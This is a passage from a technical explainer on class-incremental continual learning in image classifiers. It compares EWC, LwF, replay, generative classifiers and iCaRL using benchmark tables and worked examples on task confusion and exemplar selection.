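| LwF | Preserves outputs on new images | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 |
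| FROMP | Preserves outputs on stored images | 99.12 | 84.86 | 77.38 |
| DGR | Replays generated images | 99.50 | 95.57 | 90.35 |
| BI-R | Replays generated data, with added safeguards | 99.61 | 97.26 | 94.41 |
| ER | Replays stored images | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 |
| A-GEM | Blocks updates that harm stored images | 98.54 | 87.67 | 65.10 |
| Generative classifier | One generative model per class | – | – | 93.82 |
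| iCaRL | Compares images with class averages | – | – | 92.49 |

**Split CIFAR-100**

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| Joint training | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |
| Separate networks | 76.83 | – | – |
| XdG | 69.86 | – | – |
| EWC | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| SI | 74.84 | 22.58 | 8.10 |
| LwF | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
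| DGR | 71.40 | 20.52 | 9.67 |
| BI-R | 79.14 | 30.26 | 25.81 |
| ER | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| A-GEM | 73.30 | 20.51 | 20.38 |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 46.83 |
| iCaRL | – | – | 37.83 |

(FROMP required too much computation for CIFAR-100.)

On Split MNIST, EWC's accuracy falls from 99.06% when the step is given to 20.64% when it is not. The lower figure is 0.75 points better than fine-tuning, with a standard error of 0.52 points, so the difference could be chance. EWC's lead over fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100 is equally doubtful.

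Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that these methods fail because they never compare classes from different steps, such as the digits 1 and 2. They think a method may need to compare these classes either during training, through replay, or when the network classifies an image, by using one template per class. The Split MNIST results fit this explanation well, since every method above 65% accuracy stores old images or uses a generative model.

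With a shared head, LwF's two losses also conflict on every new image. For an image of a 2, the classification loss trains the network to assign all the probability to "2". The old network, trained only on 0 and 1, assigned most of the probability to those two digits, and the distillation loss trains the new network to do the same.

Even so, LwF reached 25.57% on Split CIFAR-100, more than three times the score of fine-tuning and about half that of joint training. Photographs of new objects may substitute for old photographs better than one digit does for another, but the study did not test this. The result also depends on tuning. An earlier implementation that gave the distillation loss more weight scored substantially lower on this benchmark.

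### Would a better approximation help?

EWC's failure might come from its crude approximation of the posterior, perhaps from how it calculates the Fisher information. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions of this calculation on CIFAR-10, taught in five steps with separate heads. The exact calculation gave 84.9% accuracy, or 84.6% when it used only 500 old images. A common shortcut, the "empirical Fisher", uses only the derivative for the correct class and gave 83.3%. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, simplify further by adding the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so opposite gradients cancel. This version gave 83.4%. Training without protection against forgetting gave 69.5%.

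The suitable value of λ also differs greatly between versions, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Published results for EWC may therefore be too low wherever researchers copied λ from a paper that used another version. This cannot explain the class-incremental failure in the 2022 comparison, which used exact values and tuned λ.

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, improved the posterior instead. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow procedure that draws samples of the weights from the true posterior if it runs long enough. They then fitted a mixture of bell curves to these samples and used it as the prior for the next step. Their network had only ten hidden units and learned to separate two classes of points in a plane, with the points for each step in a new region. It made no errors when trained on all the steps together,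 but it still forgot when trained on them in sequence. A cruder Bayesian method with separate heads clearly did better, so the heads were preserving the old knowledge, rather than the posterior.

This shows how hard the Bayesian remedy is to carry out, even in a tiny network, but it does not refute the principle. Kessler and colleagues identify the fitted mixture as the weak point, because it assigned too little probability to weights that the next step needed. With an exact posterior, the order of the data makes no difference, and the result is the same as for joint training. Exact inference would also supply the missing comparison between a 1 and a 2, if the network was capable of it.

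Kessler and colleagues show why that proviso matters with a model that estimates a single average. It receives 110 observations scattered around −1 and then 110 around 1. Exact inference gives an estimate near 0, which is wrong for both groups, and if the groups differ in size, the estimate is closer to the larger one. They call this forgetting despite exact inference. But joint training would give the same answer, so the error arises because the model can represent only one average.

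### When the step is known or the data cannot be kept

In some systems, the step each input belongs to is known. A factory camera, for example, might use one head for each production line. In the 2022 comparison, EWC scores just below separate small networks on both benchmarks. LwF beats the separate networks by 1.8 points on Split CIFAR-100 and almost matches joint training, presumably because what it learns in one step helps with the others.

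*In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (Oren and Wolf, 2021) argues that researchers had underrated LwF by testing it with outdated networks. Oren and Wolf divided CIFAR-100 into 20 steps. With an older network that used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, LwF reached 31.3% accuracy. Removing dropout raised this to 75.5%, and a wide modern network reached 79.4%. Randomly flipping, shifting and recolouring the training images raised accuracy to 86.6%, compared with 93.2% for joint training and 75.2% for EWC. Oren and Wolf had expected these changes to help because the new images would cover more of the range of the old ones. This fits the idea that LwF depends on new images being good stand-ins for old ones. Their EWC result may be too low, since they took its settings from another paper.

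EWC's importance values do help when the step is known. *Fishers for Free?* (2025), which tests a way to estimate them with less computation, found that they worked significantly better than giving every weight equal stiffness. The paper leaves out class-incremental learning because EWC has performed poorly there.

The other argument for these methods is that they don't require storing old training data. Li and Hoiem had in mind cases where the old data was never recorded or belongs to someone else. When even a few old images can't be stored, replay isn't possible, and the fair comparison is with other methods that store none.

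### Corrected versions of EWC

Two papers from 2026 make that comparison or revise EWC for it, and both find the same flaw in the usual calculation, which is that an image counts less the better the network has learned it. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct one a logit of 5 and the others 0, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.943. The empirical Fisher multiplies the squared features by the squared error, (1 − 0.943)², which is only about 0.003. The exact Fisher uses 0.943 × 0.057 = 0.054 instead, which shrinks more slowly as the network learns the image but also approaches zero.

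In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) propose EWC-DR, which reverses the sign of every logit while calculating importance. When the network is confident and correct, this reversal gives the correct class almost no probability, so its squared error rises to nearly 1 and the penalty strongly discourages changes to the weights behind that answer. Unlike the original penalty, EWC-DR is not derived from Bayes' rule.

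They compared it with EWC, SI, online EWC and memory aware synapses (MAS) on CIFAR-100 and on 100 classes of ImageNet, without stored images. Online EWC lets old importance values fade, and MAS measures how much the raw outputs change when each weight changes. The table gives final accuracy when the classes are added in ten equal steps, and when training starts with 50 classes and adds five more in each of ten steps.

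| Method | CIFAR-100, equal steps | CIFAR-100, 50 first | ImageNet-100, equal steps | ImageNet-100, 50 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.6% | 11.5% | 10.6% | 5.8% |
| SI | 9.9% | 11.3% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Online EWC | 17.5% | 26.4% | 12.8% | 16.1% |
| MAS | 23.4% | 29.1% | 24.4% | 13.7% |
| EWC-DR | 29.4% | 44.9% | 35.0% | 58.9% |

When classes are added in equal steps, EWC scores about the same as a network that recognises only the last ten classes. EWC-DR does much better, so anchoring weights works better for new classes than the 2022 results suggested. On CIFAR-100, with 50 classes learned first, EWC-DR had an average incremental accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 27.4% for a version of LwF with a shared head and 54.2% for iCaRL with 20 stored images per class. FeTrIL, a 2023 method that also stores no images, scored higher than EWC-DR on a single class order, with 65.2% compared with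 62.1%.

Much of the gain may come from the network hardly changing after its first 50 classes, as Kim and Han found for other methods. EWC-DR's advantage is smaller with equal steps, and with 20 equal steps the method ends at 18.0% on CIFAR-100. Liu and Chang also built their experiments on PyCIL, whose batch shortcut may have weakened the ordinary EWC they compared with EWC-DR.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, keeps the logits as they are and divides each old example's contribution to the importance by the squared length of its output error plus a small constant. Well-learned examples then count about as much as badly learned ones. This also limits the influence of wrong labels. In a small network trained with 5% of its labels flipped, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance under ordinary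 EWC and 5% under the corrected version.

Wiest also tested a vision transformer on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet classes. With the best settings for each method, the corrected version reached 63.3%, ordinary EWC 59.8% and EWC-DR 56.9%, so reversing the logits does not always help. In a stricter test, Wiest chose λ on separate validation data and used ten class orders. The corrected version then beat ordinary EWC by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

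The differences were larger when a network learned to outline objects in photographs, first from 15 classes and then from five more. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 9.2% without protection, 9.5% with EWC, 30.8% with EWC-DR and 46.8% with Wiest's version, again with the best settings for each. On a sequence of language tasks, the stricter test showed no clear difference between the corrected version and ordinary EWC.

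## Why classes never trained together are confused

A network that forgot nothing could still fail at class-incremental learning. Suppose it learns to tell red squares from blue squares in one step and red circles from blue circles in the next. Colour is enough to solve either step, so the network may never learn to detect shape. It then can't tell a red square from a red circle, however well it remembers both steps. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar illustration. Researchers call it task confusion when a network cannot tell apart classes from different steps because training never required it to compare them.

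Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) formalized this idea mathematically. They argue that task confusion, rather than forgetting, causes most of the accuracy loss in class-incremental learning.

### Counting the missing comparisons

A classifier can be treated as a collection of judgements between two classes, with its loss split into one loss for each pair. These losses form a matrix with a row and a column for every class. If the classes are listed in the order they were learned, pairs from the same step form square blocks along the diagonal. Step-by-step training reduces the losses inside these blocks but doesn't train on pairs of classes from different steps.

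Ten classes make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. When a network learns them two at a time, each step contains a single pair, so training covers 5 pairs and misses 40.

| Classes and steps | All pairs | Within a step | Across steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 5 steps of 2 | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| 100 classes, 10 steps of 10 | 4,950 | 450 | 4,500 |
| 100 classes, 20 steps of 5 | 4,950 | 200 | 4,750 |
| 10 classes, one at a time | 45 | 0 | 45 |

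When each step has its own softmax, no loss compares the logits of classes from different steps. Suppose a network learned cats and dogs in one step and horses and sheep in the next. It gives a photograph of a cat the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog, 2 for horse and 0 for sheep, so it correctly chooses cat. Adding 5 to the horse and sheep logits for every image leaves the probabilities within the second step at 0.88 and 0.12, but it raises the horse logit to 7, and the network now classifies the cat as a horse. All the within-step losses are the same as before, so within-step training doesn't favor the first set of logits over the second.

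The networks described so far are discriminative classifiers, which learn the probability of each class given the input. According to the Infeasibility Theorem of Khademi Nori and Kim, such a classifier does not reach the lowest possible loss over all pairs even if it minimises every within-step loss and so forgets nothing. The theorem assumes that training minimises only the within-step losses, and that these are "incompatible" with the across-step losses, meaning that minimising the within-step losses does not also minimise the across-step ones.

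### How much the theorem rules out

The incompatibility assumption is very close to the conclusion, because if minimising the within-step losses leaves the other losses too high, a learner that minimises only the within-step losses will fall short. The theorem can't settle whether the assumption holds for real networks. In the cat example, the two kinds of loss don't conflict, because the first set of logits suits both, but training lacks the information to choose that set. A network whose features already captured shape as well as colour might also separate squares from circles without ever comparing them. The theorem is therefore better read as showing that within-step training cannot guarantee good results than as showing that it must always fail.

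The assumption about training also limits where the theorem applies. Replay violates it by mixing old images with new ones, which adds across-step losses to the objective. Even plain fine-tuning with a shared softmax does not quite fit the assumption, because it pushes down the old classes' scores on new images. This compares classes across steps, though only in one direction, since there are no old images.

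Khademi Nori and Kim also conjecture that discriminative learners without replay cannot exceed 100/T percent accuracy after T steps, or 20% after five steps and 10% after ten. A network would reach this limit if it perfectly distinguished the classes within each step but guessed at random which step an input belonged to. They admit that some published results are higher, such as Learning without Forgetting's 25.57% on Split CIFAR-100.

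The conjecture often holds, but the "labels trick" is a more damaging counterexample because it trains exactly as the theorem describes, with a softmax that includes only the current step's classes. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (van de Ven, Li and Tolias, 2021) reports that the method exceeded the ceiling on the ten handwritten digits, reaching 32.46% in five steps with no pretraining and no old data. On CIFAR-10 it stayed below the ceiling, at 18.43%.

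### Learning each class's own distribution

A generative classifier reverses the question. Instead of learning how probable each class is given an input, it learns how probable each input is given the class. Bayes' rule then supplies the answer:

probability of class given input ∝ probability of input given class × overall probability of class

Suppose a classifier identifies animals by weight alone and describes each species with a bell curve. Cats average 4 kg with a standard deviation of 1, and dogs average 20 kg with a standard deviation of 8. At 5 kg, the cat curve has a height of 0.242 and the dog curve 0.009, so if the species are equally common, the animal is a cat with a probability of 0.97. The classifier then learns foxes, which average 6.5 kg with a standard deviation of 1.5. The fox curve has a height of 0.161 at 5 kg, so the probabilities become 0.59 for cat, 0.39 for fox and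 0.02 for dog. The classifier never needed cat and fox data at the same time, because it compares the two species only when it classifies an animal.

This is the idea behind the Feasibility Theorem of Khademi Nori and Kim. In a generative model, the loss for each class model depends only on that class's data, so training one class at a time omits no across-step losses. The generative model can therefore reach its optimum this way, as long as later training doesn't damage the earlier class models.

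Van de Ven, Li and Tolias had already built such a classifier. For each class they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short random code and reconstructs the input from it. To classify an image, they sampled 10,000 codes per class to estimate the image's probability under each model, then chose the class with the highest estimate. The table gives final accuracy in percent. CIFAR-100 had ten steps and the other datasets had five. Every method used pretrained layers on CIFAR-100 and Core50. The 50 objects in Core50 were grouped into ten classes.

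| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Core50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.92 | 18.74 | 7.96 | 18.65 |
| Labels trick | 32.46 | 18.43 | 23.68 | 42.59 |
| Best method replaying generated data | 91.30 | 17.21 | 34.38 | 62.68 |
| Generative classifier | 93.79 | 56.03 | 49.55 | 70.81 |
| Joint training | 98.23 | 82.07 | 54.08 | 71.85 |

Khademi Nori and Kim report nearly the same result on CIFAR-100 for the generative classifier (49.53%) and joint training (54.08%). The small gap is weaker support for their theorem than it seems, because it is partly due to both classifiers using the same modest pretrained layers. On CIFAR-10, where each method had to learn its own features, the generative classifier scored 26 points below joint training. The theorem guarantees only the best result that a given generative model can achieve, which may be far below that of a good discriminative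 network trained on all classes together.

The class models can be useful for classification even if they generate poor images. On CIFAR-10, their images were poor, and an ordinary softmax classifier trained on them reached only 13.71% accuracy. Classifying by comparing probabilities from the same models reached 56.03%. Streaming linear discriminant analysis is an even simpler generative classifier, which describes each class by its own average and a spread shared by all classes.

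The method needs a lot of computation at test time: with 100 classes and 10,000 codes per class, one image requires a million evaluations. A single code per class still gave 45.02% on CIFAR-100, so most of these evaluations improve accuracy only slightly. Memory use is harder to reduce because every new class needs its own model. Van de Ven, Li and Tolias suggest that the models should share parts, but then training on new classes could again damage the old models.

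More recent work has tried stronger generative models. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) divides ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five and trains a separate image generator on each. The combined generators avoided the forgetting seen in an ordinary network trained on one group and then the other. Ten classes are too few to show whether this would work at a large scale.

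Classes can also be confused with one another when each has its own model. *Reducing Class-wise Confusion for Incremental Learning with Disentangled Manifolds* (2025) gives every class a small autoencoder, but finds that confusion between classes builds up as the data distribution drifts. To counter this, it adds a loss that pushes samples of other classes away within each class's space. This loss reintroduces the comparisons between classes that the Feasibility Theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

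Khademi Nori and Kim returned to replay in *Autoencoder-Based Hybrid Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025). The paper still describes replay and generative classifiers as the only strategies that have proved effective against task confusion, but it describes generative classifiers as less accurate than the state of the art.

### Recognising the right step

Another way to analyse the problem is to ask what a good class-incremental classifier must be able to do, however it was trained. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the probability of a class into two factors:

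probability of class = probability of its step × probability of the class within that step

Suppose a network sees a photograph of a cat and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the cat-and-dog step and 0.4 to the horse-and-sheep step. Within the first step it gives cat 0.9, and within the second it gives horse 0.7. The overall probability of cat is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and that of horse is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The table shows what happens when one factor changes.

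| Case | Correct step | Cat within step | Cat | Horse | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Perfect within the step | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Better at identifying the step | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Worse at identifying the step | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 1.31 |

In the last row the network predicts "horse", although it still separates cats from dogs as well as before. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the total loss is the loss for identifying the step plus the loss within the step. The total is small exactly when both losses are small.

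Kim and colleagues then link step identification to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike the training data. Each step gets a detector that estimates the probability that an image belongs to that step. Dividing each estimate by the sum of all the estimates gives the step probabilities. They prove that good detectors lead to good step identification, and vice versa.

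The detectors need to be better as the number of steps grows. Suppose each detector gives a score of 0.9 to images from its own step and 0.1 to all others. With two steps, the correct step gets a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. With ten steps, it gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.5, and with 100 steps, it gets only 0.08.

Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 in ten steps without stored images. They used HAT, which shields parameters important to earlier steps, and SupSup, which finds a separate subnetwork for each step. Both methods almost eliminate forgetting when each image's step is known. They combined each with CSI, a training method for detection that uses rotated images as stand-ins for images from outside the step. The detection score in the table is the probability that a step's detector ranks a random image from its own step above one from another step.

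| Method | Detection | Accuracy, step known | Accuracy, step unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 77.7% | 84.0% | 41.1% |
| HAT with CSI | 84.5% | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| SupSup | 79.2% | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| SupSup with CSI | 86.8% | 93.0% | 65.1% |

When HAT wasn't given the step, it still correctly classified about half of the images it got right with the step. With CSI, this share rose to 69%. All four results are far above the conjectured ceiling of 10%.

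CSI also improved accuracy within the steps, so better detection cannot explain all of the gain. A cleaner test used ODIN, which adjusts the inputs and outputs of an already trained network. It raised SupSup's detection score by 1.4 points and its accuracy by 2.2. Accuracy also moved in the same direction as detection for most other methods. The exception was a version of Learning without Forgetting with stored images. Its detection score fell by 1.2 points, but its accuracy rose by 6.6 because the adjustment reduced its bias towards recent classes.

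That version started with a detection score of 88.3%, higher than HAT with CSI, yet its accuracy was only 45.3%. Combining good detectors can still give the wrong class if their scores are on different scales, as in the cat example, where adding 5 to two logits changed the answer. Kim and colleagues therefore used a small store of old images to rescale each step's outputs. This raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 63.3% to 65.2% with ten steps, and from 54.6% to 58.0% with twenty.

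The decomposition specifies what a finished network must achieve but not how to train it, as Kim and colleagues concede. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) proves that class-incremental learning is learnable. This does not contradict the Infeasibility Theorem, because the proof assumes that out-of-distribution detection is learnable. Ordinary within-step training may not give a network that ability.

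Later papers question whether standalone detectors are the best approach. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, point out that an ordinary detector must handle any unfamiliar input, whereas here the alternatives are the other steps. They compare how likely an image is under one step with how likely it is under the others, using replayed images and what the network has learned about those steps. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, object to separate subnetworks more generally, because each one learns without seeing the boundaries between all the classes and produces different features for the same image, which makes their outputs hard to compare. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) calls this "task isolation"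 and proposes keeping the feature space consistent from step to step.

### Do the features need comparisons across steps?

The missing comparisons could harm the features, as in the example with colours and shapes, or only the output layer. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tested this with two versions of replay on CIFAR-100. In one, the softmax for each image covered all the classes so far. In the other, it covered only the classes from that image's own step, so the features were never trained to distinguish classes from different steps. After each step, they froze the features in both versions and retrained the output layer to compare all the classes, using the same number of stored images for each class.

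| Steps | Old images per class | Features compare all classes | Features compare within steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 31.5% | 27.4% |
| 10 | 20 | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| 10 | All | 66.8% | 56.6% |
| 20 | 20 | 34.2% | 26.8% |
| 20 | All | 67.0% | 51.8% |

When the classes were learned in ten steps and all old images were stored, comparing classes across steps improved the features by 10.2 points. The version without these comparisons gained 21.8 points from storing all old images instead of 20 per class. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that missing cross-step features are not the main reason replay falls short of joint training. They suspect that seeing more old data lets the steps improve one another's features. Part of the gain may also have come from training the head on far more images.

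This result weakens the claim that task confusion causes most of the loss, but it does not show that the network can do without comparisons across steps, since both versions retrained the head on all classes. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), which studies networks that grow a new branch at each step and replay old images, derives one condition for separating classes within a step and another for separating them across steps. If the frozen branches produce similar features for old and new images, the new branch has to provide the remaining separation.

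Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also argue that the usual measure exaggerates forgetting. A network chooses among ten classes after the first step and among 100 after the tenth, so its accuracy on the first ten would fall even if it forgot nothing. Their measure fixes the set of classes, for example those from the first three steps, and allows only those as answers in every later test. With 20 stored images per class, average forgetting over ten steps was 28.8 points by the usual measure and 0.4 by theirs.

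Their measure can miss some forgetting, however. The first full test on the classes from three steps comes after training on the third, which may already have damaged what the network learned in the first two. With five stored images per class, measured forgetting was only 1.6 points, although the network's final accuracy was 19.1%.

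## iCaRL: keeping a few old examples

Even a small store of old images lets a network compare old and new classes during training. iCaRL, the method that Rebuffi and colleagues introduced along with their definition of class-incremental learning, keeps a fixed number of old images, called exemplars. When new classes arrive, it goes through five stages:

1. Combine the new training images with the exemplars of the old classes.
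2. Run the current network on all these images and record its outputs for the old classes.
3. Add outputs for the new classes and train the whole network on the combined set.
4. Discard some exemplars of each old class to make room.
5. Choose exemplars for each new class.

iCaRL classifies an image by comparing the image's features with the average features of each class's exemplars and picking the closest class, instead of using the output layer.

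### The training loss

iCaRL replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid function for each class:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Each output lies between 0 and 1, but the outputs need not sum to one, so one class can gain without another losing. The loss adds up one term per class:

−target × log(output) − (1 − target) × log(1 − output)

For a new class, the target is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. For an old class, it is the output recorded in stage 2. If a network that knows cats and dogs learns horses and sheep, the targets might be:

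| Image | Cat (old) | Dog (old) | Horse (new) | Sheep (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph of a sheep | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Stored photograph of a dog | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The dog image's label is used only to set the targets for "horse" and "sheep" to 0. The target for "dog" is the network's earlier output, 0.80, rather than 1, so the network learns to reproduce its earlier outputs, including any mistakes.

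The derivative of each term with respect to the logit is the output minus the target. In fine-tuning, every new image pushes the old classes' weights down. In iCaRL, the outputs for the old classes equal their targets when the step begins, so there is no push. Once training changes the features, these outputs move and the loss pushes them back toward their targets. Sigmoid outputs also avoid the conflict in Learning without Forgetting with a shared softmax, because the sheep output can rise to 1 while the dog output stays at 0.10.

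### Choosing and discarding exemplars

The memory holds at most K images, divided equally among the classes learned so far. For CIFAR-100, Rebuffi and colleagues set K to 2,000:

| Classes so far | Exemplars per class | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 40% |
| 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 50 | 40 | 8% |
| 100 | 20 | 4% |

When the last ten classes arrive, the network trains on 500 images of each new class and about 22 of each old one. Later methods try to correct this imbalance. Since each class needs at least one exemplar, a memory of 2,000 images can cover at most 2,000 classes.

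iCaRL chooses exemplars by herding. It first computes the average features of all the training images in a class. Then it picks images one at a time, each time taking the one that brings the average of the chosen images closest to the class average.

If a class has five images and a single feature, whose values are 4, 7, 8, 15 and 16, the class average is 10. Herding first picks 8, the closest value. Next it picks 15, because 8 and 15 average 11.5, closer to 10 than any other pair that includes 8. Then it picks 7, which brings the average to exactly 10. Taking the two images closest to the class average would have given 8 and 7, which average 7.5.

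By the time the quota shrinks, most of the training images are gone, so iCaRL cannot choose again. Instead, it drops the exemplars it picked last. The remaining ones still represent the class fairly well because herding kept their average close to the class average at every stage.

### Why the averages follow the features

Suppose cat images have the features (1, 0) and dog images (0, 1), and the output layer uses these two vectors as its weights. Learning new classes then rotates all the features by 60 degrees. Cat images now have the features (0.5, 0.87) and dog images (−0.87, 0.5).

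| Classifier | Cat score of a cat image | Dog score of a cat image |
|---|---|---|
| Old output weights | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Recomputed averages | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The old weights now classify the cat as a dog. iCaRL runs its stored cat and dog images through the changed network and gets new averages that have rotated with the features. Output weights don't automatically change with the features, so training has to correct them separately. iCaRL stores images instead of their features because stored features would become outdated.

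Recomputing the averages cannot help if training has made the feature extractor produce similar features for cats and dogs. Rebuffi and colleagues found that estimating each class average from only a few exemplars hardly lowers accuracy. When they used all the old training images instead, which a real incremental learner would not have, accuracy rose only from 64.1% to 64.5% with ten classes per step, and from 57.0% to 59.3% with two.

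The rule also prevents a recent class from being chosen merely because it has a longer weight vector, since iCaRL scales all features and class averages to length one.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a 32-layer network for 70 passes through the data at each step and averaged the results over ten class orders. They also removed parts of iCaRL in different combinations to find out which ones matter. The table gives average incremental accuracy.

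| Classes per step | iCaRL | Exemplars and distillation, ordinary outputs | Exemplars and nearest mean, no distillation | Exemplars only, ordinary outputs | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0% | 36.6% | 57.6% | 57.0% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 50.9% | 57.9% | 56.7% | 32.6% |
| 10 | 64.1% | 59.3% | 59.9% | 58.1% | 44.4% |
| 20 | 67.2% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| 50 | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% | 61.5% | 64.5% |

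Exemplars help most when there are many steps. With two classes per step, a network using exemplars alone scored 57.0%, compared with 11.7% for distillation alone. With only two steps of 50 classes, distillation alone did slightly better than exemplars alone.

When classes were added two at a time, classifying with the ordinary outputs instead of the nearest mean reduced iCaRL's accuracy from 57.0% to 36.6%, although the features were the same. Ordinary outputs also reached 57.0% when the network trained on exemplars without distillation, so the drop comes from combining ordinary outputs with distillation and doesn't show that output layers can't cope with drift. Over 50 steps, distillation copies the old outputs 49 times, and errors probably build up. Without distillation, the exemplars' true labels can correct these errors.

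iCaRL's 64.1% looks close to the 68.6% of joint training, but it is an average that includes early tests on only ten or twenty classes. Final accuracy is much lower. Subedi (2026), in *Uniform Herding*, reimplemented iCaRL with an 18-layer network and the same memory of 2,000 images, and measured a final accuracy of 42.3% after ten steps.

Rebuffi and colleagues also plotted confusion matrices, which show how often a classifier assigns images of each class to every other class. After ten steps of ten new classes each, the fine-tuned network predicted only the last ten classes. The network trained with distillation but no exemplars also favoured recent classes, though less strongly. A network whose features were frozen after the first step favoured the first ten classes. iCaRL's correct answers and mistakes were spread fairly evenly over all the classes.

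### Later tests of iCaRL's parts

Subedi proposes reselecting the exemplars after every step, using the current features. This requires a pool of candidates up to three times the size of the memory. The method reached 44.0% final accuracy, but its training loss also differs from iCaRL's, so the 1.7-point gain may not come from the new choice of exemplars.

The tests that change one part of this method at a time are more informative:

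| Version | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.0% | 17.2 points |
| Output layer instead of nearest mean | 33.5% | 47.6 points |
| Random exemplars instead of herding | 41.6% | 18.4 points |
| No distillation | 42.5% | 28.9 points |
| Memory of 500 images | 34.0% | 30.5 points |
| Memory of 4,000 images | 47.3% | 13.3 points |

Forgetting here means the average drop from each group's best accuracy to its final accuracy. Nearest-mean classification matters most. The output layer's scores in this method already do not depend on the lengths of the weight vectors, so its poor result must have another cause, such as drift or weight vectors that point in the wrong direction. Removing distillation greatly increases forgetting but lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, which implies that the network learned each group better at first and then lost more. The experiments used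 one class order and three runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

An argument in *CARES* (2026) makes herding's modest benefit less surprising. Stored images influence training only in later steps, so the best images to keep are those that will best preserve accuracy then. Herding instead chooses images that match the class average under the current features.

### Plain experience replay

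Experience replay is simpler than iCaRL. *TypiCore* (2026), a paper on time-series data, describes it as combining new examples with a random batch from memory at each training step and minimizing a weighted sum of the cross-entropy on each. The memory is a random sample of all the examples seen so far. One way to maintain it is reservoir sampling. Once the memory holds K examples, the n-th example enters with probability K/n and replaces a random one, so every example seen so far is equally likely to be in memory.

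Plain replay often works about as well as more elaborate methods. In the 2022 comparison, it came within 0.3 points of iCaRL on Split CIFAR-100. In Subedi's experiments, however, a version of it reached only 28.6%, nearly 14 points below iCaRL. The different conditions probably matter. The 2022 comparison allowed 100 stored images per class and froze most of the feature extractor, while Subedi's networks ended with 20 images per class and trained every layer.

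*Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (Bobiev, Khan and Kazmi, 2021) describes earlier work that traces replay's weaknesses to three causes: the network overfits the stored examples, its predictions favour recent classes, and a small random sample may represent the old data poorly. With fixes for these problems, simple replay outperformed iCaRL and several other methods, sometimes by a wide margin.

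Other versions store more information with each example. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) stores the logits the network produced when the example was saved, and trains the current network to produce similar ones. A variant also trains on the true labels. iCaRL recomputes its targets with the latest network at every step, so they include any forgetting so far, whereas stored logits do not change. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) stores a fixed reference copy of each example's features. Adding this method to experience replay reduced forgetting by 6.0 to 8.7 points on four image benchmarks.

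### Generating the old examples

In 2017, Shin and colleagues proposed generative replay, a way to replay old data without storing it. It trains a second network, the generator, to imitate the training images. When new classes arrive, the generator produces imitations of old images and the old classifier labels them. The generator and classifier then train on a mixture of these imitations and the new images.

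In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) tested replay with generated images of handwritten digits. In class-incremental learning, adding one generated image to each batch of 128 new ones was enough to beat every method without replay. Shrinking the generator's hidden layers to ten units made the images visibly worse but reduced accuracy only moderately. A few images or poor ones no longer sufficed when the researchers reset the classifier before each step, so that it had to relearn the old digits from generated images, which shows that replay needs much less data to preserve knowledge than to teach it from scratch.

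Generative replay failed on CIFAR-100, doing worse than fine-tuning even when the network was given each image's step. The generated images were too poor, and training a better generator in steps is hard because the generator also forgets. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) reports a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which generative replay reached 15.3% accuracy, barely above fine-tuning's 15.0%. Experience replay, which stores real images, reached 41.3% with less than a tenth of the memory.

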